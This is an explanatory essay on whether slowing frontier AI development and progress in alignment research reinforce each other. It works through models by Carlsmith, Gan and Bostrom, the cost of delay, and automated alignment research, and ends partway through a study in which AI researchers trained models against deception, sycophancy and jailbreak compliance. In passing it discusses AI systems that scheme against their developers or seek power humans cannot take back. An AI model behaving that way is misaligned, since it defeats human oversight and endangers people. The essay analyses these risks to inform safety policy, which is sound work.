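# Why capability restraint and alignment progress work as complements

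## What are capability restraint and alignment progress?

Capability restraint and alignment progress are two ways to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Capability restraint means steering, slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI systems when safety requires it. Alignment progress means getting better, at a given level of capability, at building AI systems that do what their developers intend.

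Developers make a modern AI system by training a model on very large amounts of data. Training and running the system both take compute, meaning chips, the data centers that house them, and electricity. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time. Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its developers intend, and misalignment matters more as systems become more capable. A weak system that misreads its instructions is a nuisance, but some researchers fear that a much stronger one with goals its developers never intended would seek power that humans could not take back. This outcome is usually called loss of control.

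### Three security factors

Much of the vocabulary comes from *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, a series of essays that Joe Carlsmith writes in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He uses "problem profile" for the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, which nobody gets to choose. For example, some kinds of training may tend to produce systems that scheme against their developers, and keeping a system's reasoning readable to humans may greatly reduce its performance. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that civilization would handle successfully, and people can widen it through effort. Carlsmith does not demand a plan that works for the worst problem profile, since a developer who holds out for provable safety may neglect easier measures that would help in likelier cases. But he also objects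 to approaches that imply, if the problem is hard, that "our plan is to die."

On his account, competence rests mainly on three "security factors": safety progress, risk evaluation, and capability restraint. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It is broader than alignment progress because it also covers locking down the environment in which an AI system runs and hardening the rest of the world against attack by rogue systems. Alignment is still its core, and most of the argument is about alignment. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step of development is, for instance by testing systems for dangerous abilities or extrapolating trends.

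Carlsmith relates these factors using a deliberately crude model that places the power of AI systems on a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier (F), the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, whose upper limit (S) is the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The task is to keep F below S while both rise. Safety progress raises S and makes it easier to reach a given level safely, while restraint holds F down. Developers use risk evaluation to find out where F and S are and where the next training run would put them, but evaluation doesn't change either one. Reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely therefore takes enough safety progress to bring it within the safety range, and enough restraint not to build it before then.

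His other analogy is a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a rather weak flashlight and a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly. The flashlight represents risk evaluation, the lamp represents safety progress, and restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

A commenter on *AI for AI safety*, the next essay in the series, whom Carlsmith addresses as John, doubted that this was a good way to divide up the problem. He asked whose F and S were meant, since developers have different ones and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Even for a single company, he found the safety range ambiguous. It might mean what the company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, which in his opinion no company of more than about ten people has ever managed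 in a new field. Or it might mean what the company could deploy safely given how its staff actually coordinate, which could be far less. He also asked who does the measuring, how the results reach the people who decide, and why those people would act on them. He saw no reason to treat F and S as separate quantities unless they were mostly independent or most interventions moved only one of them, which he thought false.

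Carlsmith answered that his earlier essay had already named many of these complications. In it, he does write that developers have different frontiers and safety ranges, that one may be careful and another not, and that fear of a rival's gains can push each to take more risk. He also distinguishes, in a footnote, what a developer can do safely from what it would do in practice. He agreed that the scheme leaves open who measures and who decides, and preferred it that way because specifying this would add too much detail. He had tried more complicated versions and dropped them. He granted that F and S are not independent, but found it natural to think of risk as rising with capability and of safety as having to keep up.

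That is a fair defense of a rough map, but the point about independence matters more than it was given credit for in the exchange, because whether restraint and alignment help each other depends on what happens to S when somebody holds F back.

### Two feedback loops

The clearest reason F and S move together is that AI labor can raise both. AI labor is the work that AI systems do, and it is limited by the compute available to run them. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help with the research that makes AI systems more capable, and the improved systems do that research better. Left alone, this loop could push F past S very quickly. In the safety loop, developers use AI systems they can already use safely to do safety work, which lets them safely use more capable systems, which then do more safety work. The hope is that the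 safety loop either outpaces the capabilities loop, by raising S fast enough, or restrains it, by improving people's judgment about when to hold F back and their ability to do so.

The application he cares about most is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work. AI systems already do parts of it. They grade other systems' outputs during training, label the internal components of neural networks, and watch a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. He imagines later systems running the whole process, from proposing an idea to interpreting the experiment. AI labor could also help with restraint, for example by improving the monitoring of chips or finding terms that rival governments could accept. He expects it to help less there, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions, which extra labor does not readily change.

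His case for the safety loop depends on how fast alignment research speeds up compared with capabilities research. If AI labor accelerates capabilities research while alignment research still waits on scarce, slow human experts, F outruns S unless somebody applies a great deal of restraint. Some people deny that the safety loop can start at all. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call the plan an "ordering error", arguing that developers would have to solve alignment before they could use the AI systems safely. Others accept that the loop could start but expect it to start late, because AI systems may become good at capabilities research before they become good at alignment research. Much also depends on whether AI systems become useful for safety work before they become able to overpower humanity.

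### Who slows down

Restraint takes several forms, which gain very different amounts of time. In the tenth essay of the series, Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several must exercise together.

A developer or country that is ahead can "burn a lead" by slowing down and using the time for safety work, without letting its rivals overtake it. It doesn't need anyone else's agreement, but it can slow down only as much as its lead allows, and leads in AI are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that races to gain a lead it can burn later also makes everyone else race faster.

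An actor can instead drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though it will fall behind. It might do this because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, or because it wants to act as it hopes others in its position would. Dropping out frees resources for safety research, which the actor can publish for everyone to use. However, the remaining actors keep racing and still pose a risk.

Collective restraint is meant to deal with those racers. A state can require all its companies to slow down on the same terms, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about this, since part of a state's job is to solve coordination problems among private firms. Restraint between countries is much harder because there is no world government to set the rules, and he is not sure that anyone should want one. Instead, there is a patchwork of treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors such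 as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls.

Controlling compute is the best way for governments to restrain AI development. Frontier training needs large, power-hungry data centers full of specialized chips, and the supply chain for those chips runs through a few firms, among them ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Data centers are easier for inspectors to find than better algorithms, which let a developer do the same with less compute. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that developers can match an earlier system's performance with half the compute after about 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). At that rate, if the leaders stop and a rogue project with a tenth of their compute does not, the project would catch up after about 3.3 halvings, or some 27 months. A project with a hundredth of the compute would need about 6.6 halvings,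 or nearly four and a half years. Across the confidence interval, the time to close the tenfold gap ranges from under a year and a half to almost four years. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, while AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that restraint based on compute could plausibly hold for a few years, but doubts that it could hold for decades.

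### Stopping and green-lighting

Red-lighting AI development means forbidding it, while green-lighting means approving the next step once a safety standard is met. The simplest regime only red-lights, shutting down nearly all AI development indefinitely and leaving the rest for later. Carlsmith concedes that this is easier to explain than a graded scheme, and that it makes sense for anyone who thinks alignment research on current kinds of AI is hopeless or likely to produce dangerous breakthroughs.

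He prefers a regime that can do both. If restraint holds for years and then starts to fail, someone needs to have used those years for alignment research on real AI systems, and the rules have to allow that research. He also suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a ban with no way to lift it. He has in mind a standing rule that applies again at each new level of capability, much like the "responsible scaling policies" in which companies tie their safeguards to what their models can do. In a domestic version, a company that wants to take a dangerous step gives a regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. The regulator approves or rejects the step but builds no AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any.

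It is hard to decide how high to set the standard. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus, because during a pause people keep dying of conditions that advanced AI might have helped to cure, and the world stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks the decision to keep waiting should depend on how much safer each additional month makes the next step. Without alignment progress, developers would have little evidence of safety to show the regulator, however long they waited.

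### Complements or competitors

Both ideas have become practical in 2026. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that AI systems are beginning to contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, and leading developers have briefly held back some of their own work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) until at least January, and that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Neither company proposes to stop for good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants development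 slow enough to steer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have already moved from capabilities to safety-related teams and that more than 100 other employees are following.

If restraint and alignment progress are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other, one would expect to see delay combined with a shift of labor into safety. Restraint gives alignment research time, and alignment research makes that time useful. Together with risk evaluation, alignment research also helps people judge when to slow down and when to go on. The picture of F and S cannot establish by itself that the two are complements. Lowering F by a notch opens the same gap as raising S by a notch, so in a snapshot they are substitutes. The case for complements depends on change over time, because a month's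 delay is worth whatever S gains during that month, and a great deal of AI labor on alignment could make that gain large.

The main rival view is that the two compete. A strict limit on compute might take away chips used for alignment experiments, and a politician who hears that alignment is going well may see less reason to slow AI development. Some advocates of restraint go further. Carlsmith interprets Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as saying that humans at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all, and should first use a long pause to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith thinks they are wrong to set alignment work aside, but he also worries that using AI labor for safety could draw attention and resources away from restraint, and that developers could use it as an excuse to press ahead.

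## When does more of one make the other more valuable?

If a month of delay is worth whatever safety improves during that month, then the case for complements depends on how the month's value changes as alignment research gets better. Economists have an exact test for this. Let V be the chance of developing advanced AI without a catastrophe, and suppose it depends on x, the amount of restraint, and y, the amount of alignment progress. The marginal value of restraint is the increase in V from one more unit of x, such as a month of delay, with y held fixed. Restraint and alignment progress are complements if an increase in y raises that marginal value, and substitutes if it lowers it. The cross-derivative ∂²V/∂x∂y measures how fast the marginal value of restraint changes as alignment progress grows, so it is positive for complements, negative for substitutes, and zero when neither affects the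 other's marginal value.

For any smooth V, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so if better alignment research makes delay more valuable, delay makes better alignment research more valuable to the same degree. The sign of this effect can change with the amounts of x and y. In Carlsmith's snapshot of the frontier and the safe limit, for example, the two are substitutes under this definition as long as each extra unit of safety margin adds less value than the one before.

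People often argue for complementarity from facts that don't establish it, such as that restraint and alignment progress are both good. Good brakes and good airbags both save lives, but better brakes make airbags less valuable because there are fewer crashes in which airbags would help.

Another argument is that both are necessary. This shows only that having zero of either is bad. It doesn't show whether the tenth unit of one raises the value of the tenth unit of the other. In the small model below, risk doesn't fall without both delay and productive research, yet past a certain point the two are substitutes.

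Support for both capability restraint and alignment research from the same people doesn't show that the two are complements. Someone who fears loss of control has reason to want both whenever each helps, even if more of one makes the other less valuable. Whether campaigning for one builds or drains support for the other is a separate political question.

### A small model

The model in this part is an invented illustration, not a forecast. It uses the hazard, the current chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which here is about 11 percent.

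Suppose that developing advanced AI with no delay carries a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that T months of delay, spent on safety research, shrink the hazard to

H = 1.386 × e^(−mT),

where m is safety productivity, the proportional cut in later hazard that a month of research buys. At m = 0.043 each month removes about 4 percent of the hazard that remains, and at m = 0.086 about 8 percent. The starting risk and the higher productivity come from a scenario in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which the next part describes.

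| Months of delay | Risk at m = 0.043 | Risk at m = 0.086 | Points removed by the latest year, m = 0.043 | Points removed by the latest year, m = 0.086 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | – | – |
| 12 | 56% | 39% | 19 | 36 |
| 24 | 39% | 16% | 17 | 23 |
| 36 | 26% | 6% | 13 | 10 |

Doubling safety productivity nearly doubles the value of the first year of delay, from 19 percentage points to 36, and also raises the value of the second year. The third year of delay is worth less when productivity is doubled, so the two are complements for the first two years and substitutes in the third. Reading across the table shows the same pattern. Doubling productivity adds nothing with no delay, 17 points with one year of delay, 23 with two years, and slightly under 20 with three.

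Higher productivity has two opposite effects on the value of the next month of delay. That month removes a larger share of the remaining hazard, but earlier months have already left less hazard to remove. The first effect is larger early in the delay, and the second is larger later. The cross-derivative is positive as long as mT × (1 − H) is below 1. If risk starts at 75 percent, the sign changes when mT reaches about 1.47, which takes 17 months at the higher productivity and 34 months at the lower. By then, risk has fallen to about 27 percent in both cases.

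By these figures, restraint and alignment progress are complements for most realistic delays. If American companies slowed down only as much as the short leads Amodei describes allow, they would usually stop well before the switch. A coordinated pause of several years could pass it. The switch also comes sooner when the initial risk is lower. If risk starts at 10 percent, the switch comes when mT is about 1.04, or after about a year at the higher productivity, when risk is already below 4 percent.

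Where the switch occurs also depends on the choice of V. If V measures the cumulative hazard removed instead of the probability of catastrophe, the switch comes earlier, at mT = 1. If V counts halvings of the hazard, the switch never comes, because the number of halvings is proportional to mT. An advocate can therefore make restraint and alignment progress look like permanent complements by counting halvings. Probability is the better measure because what matters is whether the catastrophe happens, and a halving from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth much less than one from 60 percent to 30 percent.

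### What a month of delay is worth

The small model assumes that waiting itself is harmless. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops that assumption in a model of one leading AI company during takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The company's compute doubles every six months, and the company divides it among paying customers, capability research and safety research.

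The company's AI poses two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every unit of capability gained. The distinction goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that Toby Ord uses the term "transition risk" for what Bostrom calls "step risk".

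Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that scales both dangers down together:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of capability gain) × e^(−knowledge).

Adding 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the stock of knowledge halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. In a variant where half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff period, a year's pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, removes about 44 points of risk instead of 60.

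Suppose that the company stops advancing for a month and afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway. The month's research adds m to the stock of knowledge, which removes roughly a fraction m of A, the hazard still ahead. Meanwhile the current model stays in use for an extra month and exposes the world to w, the hazard of standing still. The value of the month, measured in cumulative hazard saved, is

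v = mA − w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386, and w is only 0.00235 because the first model is not very dangerous. The value of a month of delay is 0.117 if the company spends its usual 5 percent of compute on safety research. If it also moves its capability-research compute, another 50 percent, into safety research during the delay, the value rises to 0.255. Learning then runs 2.16 times as fast on eleven times the compute. Whether restraint and alignment compete for compute depends heavily on how steeply such returns diminish. The first month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points in the first case and about 6.4 in the second.

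The formula also shows where the complementarity comes from. A small rise in m raises v by A times that amount, so better safety research adds most to the value of delay when most of the danger still lies ahead. Over a longer pause, both each month's exposure and the hazard left to remove shrink as knowledge accumulates. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start is equivalent to about 7.5 months at the initial rate. It lowers cumulative hazard by 0.875 and the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. The small model, which assumes waiting is harmless, gives 39 percent for the same pause. Moving research compute to safety during the pause lowers the risk to 15 percent.

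Faster alignment research raises m and makes a month of delay more valuable. Past alignment successes can make it less valuable, because knowledge the company already has shrinks A and w together. Suppose a breakthrough halves all the hazard before the pause begins. The hazard saved by the first month of delay also halves, from 0.117 to about 0.059. The month still adds 2.9 points to the probability of survival, because avoiding a unit of hazard raises that probability more when survival is already more likely. After a second halving, the month adds only about 2.1 points.

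A general rise in the productivity of safety research lowers the risk even with no delay, and it also reduces the hazard that a delay saves. If safety research is twice as productive throughout the takeoff period and the underlying dangers stay the same, the risk with no delay falls to about 32 percent in Gan's formulas. The first month of delay then saves less hazard than before (0.063 instead of 0.117) but lowers the risk by more, about 4.3 percentage points instead of 2.9. Restraint and alignment progress are therefore still complements at the start of the takeoff period, though by a smaller margin than the formula alone suggests.

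None of these figures is a measurement. Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and he discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and that he checked all the output himself. He fits the model to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which contributes three judgments that matter here:

- The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed.
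- Catastrophe has a 75 percent probability over that period.
- A regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it, would cut the probability to 40 percent.

Gan treats the third judgment as a 12-month pause and solves for the value of m that produces it. The claim that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard is therefore derived from someone's guess about how much a pause would help, so it can't be evidence that pauses help.

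The structure of the model is more useful than its numbers. Other forecasters put the risk far lower than 75 percent. Gan cites 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. If the starting risk is 10 percent and everything else stays the same, A and w shrink in the same proportion, so the value of a month of pause keeps its sign but falls about thirteenfold. The sign is hard to overturn at the start because w is tiny there. The first month of a pause would stop being worthwhile only if m fell to about a fiftieth of its fitted value. The harm from exposure grows as models become more dangerous, so the best time to pause is a separate question.

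### When slowing down only adds danger

When m is zero, v = mA − w reduces to −w, the loss from waiting. Gan proves more generally that if a company's safety research teaches it nothing, holding its capability research to a constant, smaller share of compute leads to a higher total hazard than going at full speed.

The proof compares two companies that climb through the same levels of capability at different speeds. Both take on the same total step hazard, which depends on how far they climb, not how fast. But the slower company spends more time at every level, and state hazard accrues over time. If a model carries a state hazard of 0.02 a month, keeping it at the frontier for ten months adds 0.2 to the total, and twenty months adds 0.4. The slower climb is therefore more dangerous unless research produces enough new knowledge to offset the extra exposure.

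In the scenario, Gan cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to 7.7 percent, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research yields nothing, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points. He also tries the same type of rule under ten versions of how safety research might work, adjusting it each time to use the same year of delay, and there it lowers the probability by between 15 and 71 points. So whether a slowdown of this kind saves lives or costs them can depend on the productivity of safety research. If instead the company takes its extra safety compute from customers and keeps developing at full speed, useless safety research leaves the risk unchanged, because nothing has slowed down. (A complete stop differs from steady slowing because compute keeps growing in the meantime, which is the problem of overhang.)

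Gan credits the accounting behind this result to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) separates risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. If most of the risk builds up over time, going slowly adds danger unless the extra time brings protection. If most of it comes from taking each step, delay adds little risk, and even modest research can justify it. Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper of the same title emphasized the first possibility. In Bostrom's summary, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could then raise the odds of long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it increased near-term risk.

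Gan's result assumes that step hazard rises in exact proportion to speed, which may well be wrong. He notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider hazard that rises more than proportionally. Moving twice as fast would then more than double the monthly danger, so crossing the same stretch of capability would be riskier overall. This seems plausible for a company that skips tests when it hurries. Restraint would then no longer be pointless without alignment progress, because slowing down would itself reduce step hazard, though this benefit would have to be weighed against the extra state hazard. Restraint and alignment progress could still be complements, since the definition requires only that better research make delay worth more.

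### How much safety must a year of delay buy?

Waiting does harm apart from the danger of current AI systems, because people keep dying of ordinary causes and other catastrophes remain possible. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if safety improves fast enough to outweigh this harm. In Binder's model, a civilization faces a steady background risk and a one-time risk when it launches superintelligence. The model's rule is to wait until the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the background risk, and then launch.

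Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyzes a similar trade-off from a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase people's expected years of life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent.

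The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that each year of waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, and that 2.5 percent of people die each year. A high starting risk then matters much less than how fast the risk falls. His formula for the best delay gives the following results when the starting risk is 50 percent.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
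|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long delay is worthwhile only when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, the work is soon done. Restraint and safety research are complements when faster research lengthens the best delay, and substitutes when it shortens it. On Bostrom's assumptions, the switch from complements to substitutes comes when research removes around 8 percent of the remaining risk a year. Even above that rate, faster research is a large benefit, because people launch sooner and at a much lower risk.

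This does mean that alignment progress can shorten the delay people choose. Binder argues that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, and concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer who learns a new technique might launch earlier. The cross-derivative can't be used to predict whether this will happen, because it measures what a month of delay would be worth, not how many months anyone will take.

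Bostrom's other variants change the numbers but not this pattern. If people care less about the distant future, delay becomes more attractive, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also much better than life now, delay becomes less attractive. With no safety progress and a starting risk above about 97 percent, the best policy is never to launch. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he recommends not fixating on the specific numbers. He adds that he has left out other important factors. One is the perspective of minimizing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), which he says could favor much longer delays.

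Carlsmith accepts the logic but thinks the bar is lower than Bostrom's numbers imply. He divides about 60 million deaths a year by a world population of about 8 billion to get a background death risk of 0.75 percent a year. In a footnote he says Bostrom's 2.5 percent seems to him importantly too high, though he has not fully traced the difference. Bostrom gets his rate by dividing one by 40 years of remaining life, as if people died at a constant rate. But most of those deaths will come late, when today's population has grown old. For a delay of a few years, only the deaths in those years count, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day also comes to a little under 0.8 percent a year. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the best delay in the 50 percent row above grows from 3.9 years to 5.7.

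Carlsmith then makes the same calculation for civilization as a whole. He assumes a 0.1 percent annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, or roughly 10 percent over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both background risks, further delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough each year. The required reduction ranges from 0.1 percentage points a year for someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival to 1 percentage point for someone who cares only about people alive today. He thinks delay could quite easily meet this threshold for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

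The level of safety needed to justify launching superintelligence could change during a pause. Waiting becomes more dangerous if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, and less dangerous if weaker AI tools improve medicine or disease surveillance. Superintelligence might also bring new dangers in the years after a safe launch, which would reduce what people lose by waiting for it.

Under the small model's assumptions, delay meets even the stricter one-point bar for years: each additional year reduces risk by more than a point for the first eight years at the lower research productivity and for the first five at the higher. Better research makes the early years of delay more valuable but shortens the time for which further delay is worthwhile. Both durations are probably too long, because the model assumes that research removes the same share of the remaining hazard every month and never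 runs out of easy problems.

The starting risk matters more here than it did for the sign of v. With Gan's productivity and a 10 percent starting risk, a year's pause would lower the risk to about 4 percent, easily enough to justify the delay. With a 1 percent starting risk, the same pause would remove only about 0.6 of a percentage point, which falls inside Carlsmith's band. Delay would be worthwhile for someone focused on humanity's long-run future but perhaps not for someone focused on people alive now. On these numbers, Carlsmith is right to criticize advocates who favor restraint at risks of 1 percent or less without asking how fast safety is improving.

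## What can AI systems doing alignment research use extra time for?

How fast safety improves during a delay depends on who does the research. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and a one-year pause gives them one more year to work. If AI systems can do the same research several times faster, they can do several years' worth of human work in that time.

Each month of delay becomes more valuable once AI systems can do alignment research, if three premises are true. First, learning to build very capable AI safely takes a great deal of research. Second, AI systems can do much of that research faster than people, and developers can run many copies of them at once. Third, even AI systems can't do it instantly, because experiments take time to run and later work builds on earlier results.

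Carlsmith defends this position in the fifth essay of his series. He focuses on building an "alignment MVP", borrowing the idea of a minimum viable product from Jan Leike. An alignment MVP is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would also count as an alignment MVP. If people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could therefore build an alignment MVP first and get its help with the rest. But they might be able to build an alignment MVP and still be unable to align a superintelligence without its help.

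Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage long pauses, and he values automated alignment research partly because it makes shorter ones more useful. He writes in his essay on restraint that how much time is available still matters even if AI systems do all the alignment work. But he also says that automation somewhat reduces the need for restraint, since human researchers working at human speed would need a much longer pause, which makes the two sound like substitutes.

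Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating, so studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like running experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI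 models).

This argument is about studying AI models, whereas Carlsmith's is about using them to do research. A model that misbehaves in realistic ways is useful to study even if humans do all the research, and a model that can run experiments speeds up research even if the experiments are on weaker models. Each makes safety research more productive, which suggests that a month of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023.

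### How much work a year of delay buys

AI labor speeds up some parts of a research project much more than others. Suppose that 20 percent of the work can't go any faster and that AI systems do the rest 100 times faster. A project that would take 100 months today would then take 20 months for the slow part and 0.8 months for the rest. The whole project would go about 4.8 times as fast (100/20.8), so 12 extra months would allow for about 58 months of work at today's pace.

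Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If s is the share of the work that can't go faster and AI systems do the rest k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

The table below applies the formula to a 12-month delay. Each entry is the number of months of work, at today's pace, that the delay allows.

| Share of work that can't go faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster |
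|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 24 | 24 |
| 20% | 43 | 58 | 60 |
| 10% | 63 | 110 | 119 |
| 5% | 83 | 202 | 236 |

The slow share soon matters more than the speed of the AI systems. Starting from 58 months, making the AI systems another ten times faster adds only about 2 months, while halving the slow share adds about 52. In the 20 percent case, the slow steps now take up 96 percent of project time, so a month of delay mostly goes to steps that AI labor can't speed up.

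The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the mix of steps stays the same. Researchers with abundant labor might plan each slow experiment more carefully and need fewer of them, which would shrink the slow share. But safety may not improve in proportion to the 58 months of work, because returns to extra research may diminish steeply, as they do in Gan's model.

Carlsmith's two claims are consistent under the same numbers. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 60 months away at today's pace, and making it safe would take 60 months of alignment work. If AI labor makes capabilities research ten times faster, the dangerous level is six months away. Human researchers at today's pace would then need 54 months of delay to finish the alignment work. With the 4.8-fold speed-up, they would need only about 6.5 months of delay, so automation greatly reduces the delay that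 safety requires.

Automation also makes a short delay much more valuable. If developers hold back for only six months, alignment researchers get 12 months in all. In that time they would finish a fifth of the job at today's pace, or 96 percent of it with the speed-up. Automation and restraint are complements until the work is nearly done, after which further delay adds little.

The delay needed therefore depends on how much alignment work remains, which nobody knows. At 4.8 times today's pace, Amodei's year or two would allow roughly five to ten years of work. Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even counting the help that AI companies expect from AI. He calls the companies' plans for that help "nebulous". Work that would take 30 years at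 today's pace would still take more than six years with the speed-up, far longer than the American lead over China. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic might have less than a month of lead to use for alignment when it matters most. Even with AI researchers, that would allow less than five months of work.

### Which steps stay slow

Some experiments take a long time no matter who designs them. An AI system may write the code for a training run in minutes, but the length of the run still depends on the chips. Carlsmith gives the example of researchers discovering that ordinary pretraining produces models that scheme against their developers. They would then have to try many different kinds of pretraining, which could quickly use up a great deal of compute.

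AI systems doing alignment research are also limited by missing data. The field is young, so they have few examples of excellent work to learn from, and there are few experts to grade their attempts. Someone also has to build the tools, interfaces and training setups that make AI systems good at this work. Carlsmith considers these practical obstacles extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to them. Developers simply have to spend the compute, money, staff time and leadership attention, and allow enough time for the work.

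People also need time to choose which problems matter, interpret ambiguous results, decide whether a safety case is good enough, and act on what the AI systems produce. Anthropic's pretraining delay is partly for slow steps like these. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company wants the time both to harden security around the next model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

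Anthropic's 14-day ban on using a new frontier model for research on future models exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, so that humans can study a new model before it helps build the next one. If the longer wait had the same exemption, the new model could do alignment research throughout. At the 4.8-fold speed-up, it could do about 67 days of work in 14 days, and about 9 to 14 months of work in 60 to 90 days. But the exemption doesn't require this work, so a company could instead leave the model idle or use it to serve customers, and far less alignment research would get done during the wait.

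### What automated researchers have done so far

The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The team, from Anthropic, its fellows program and UC Berkeley, built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

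For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard. Each one repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate evaluator tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks for that failure and measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed on each. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

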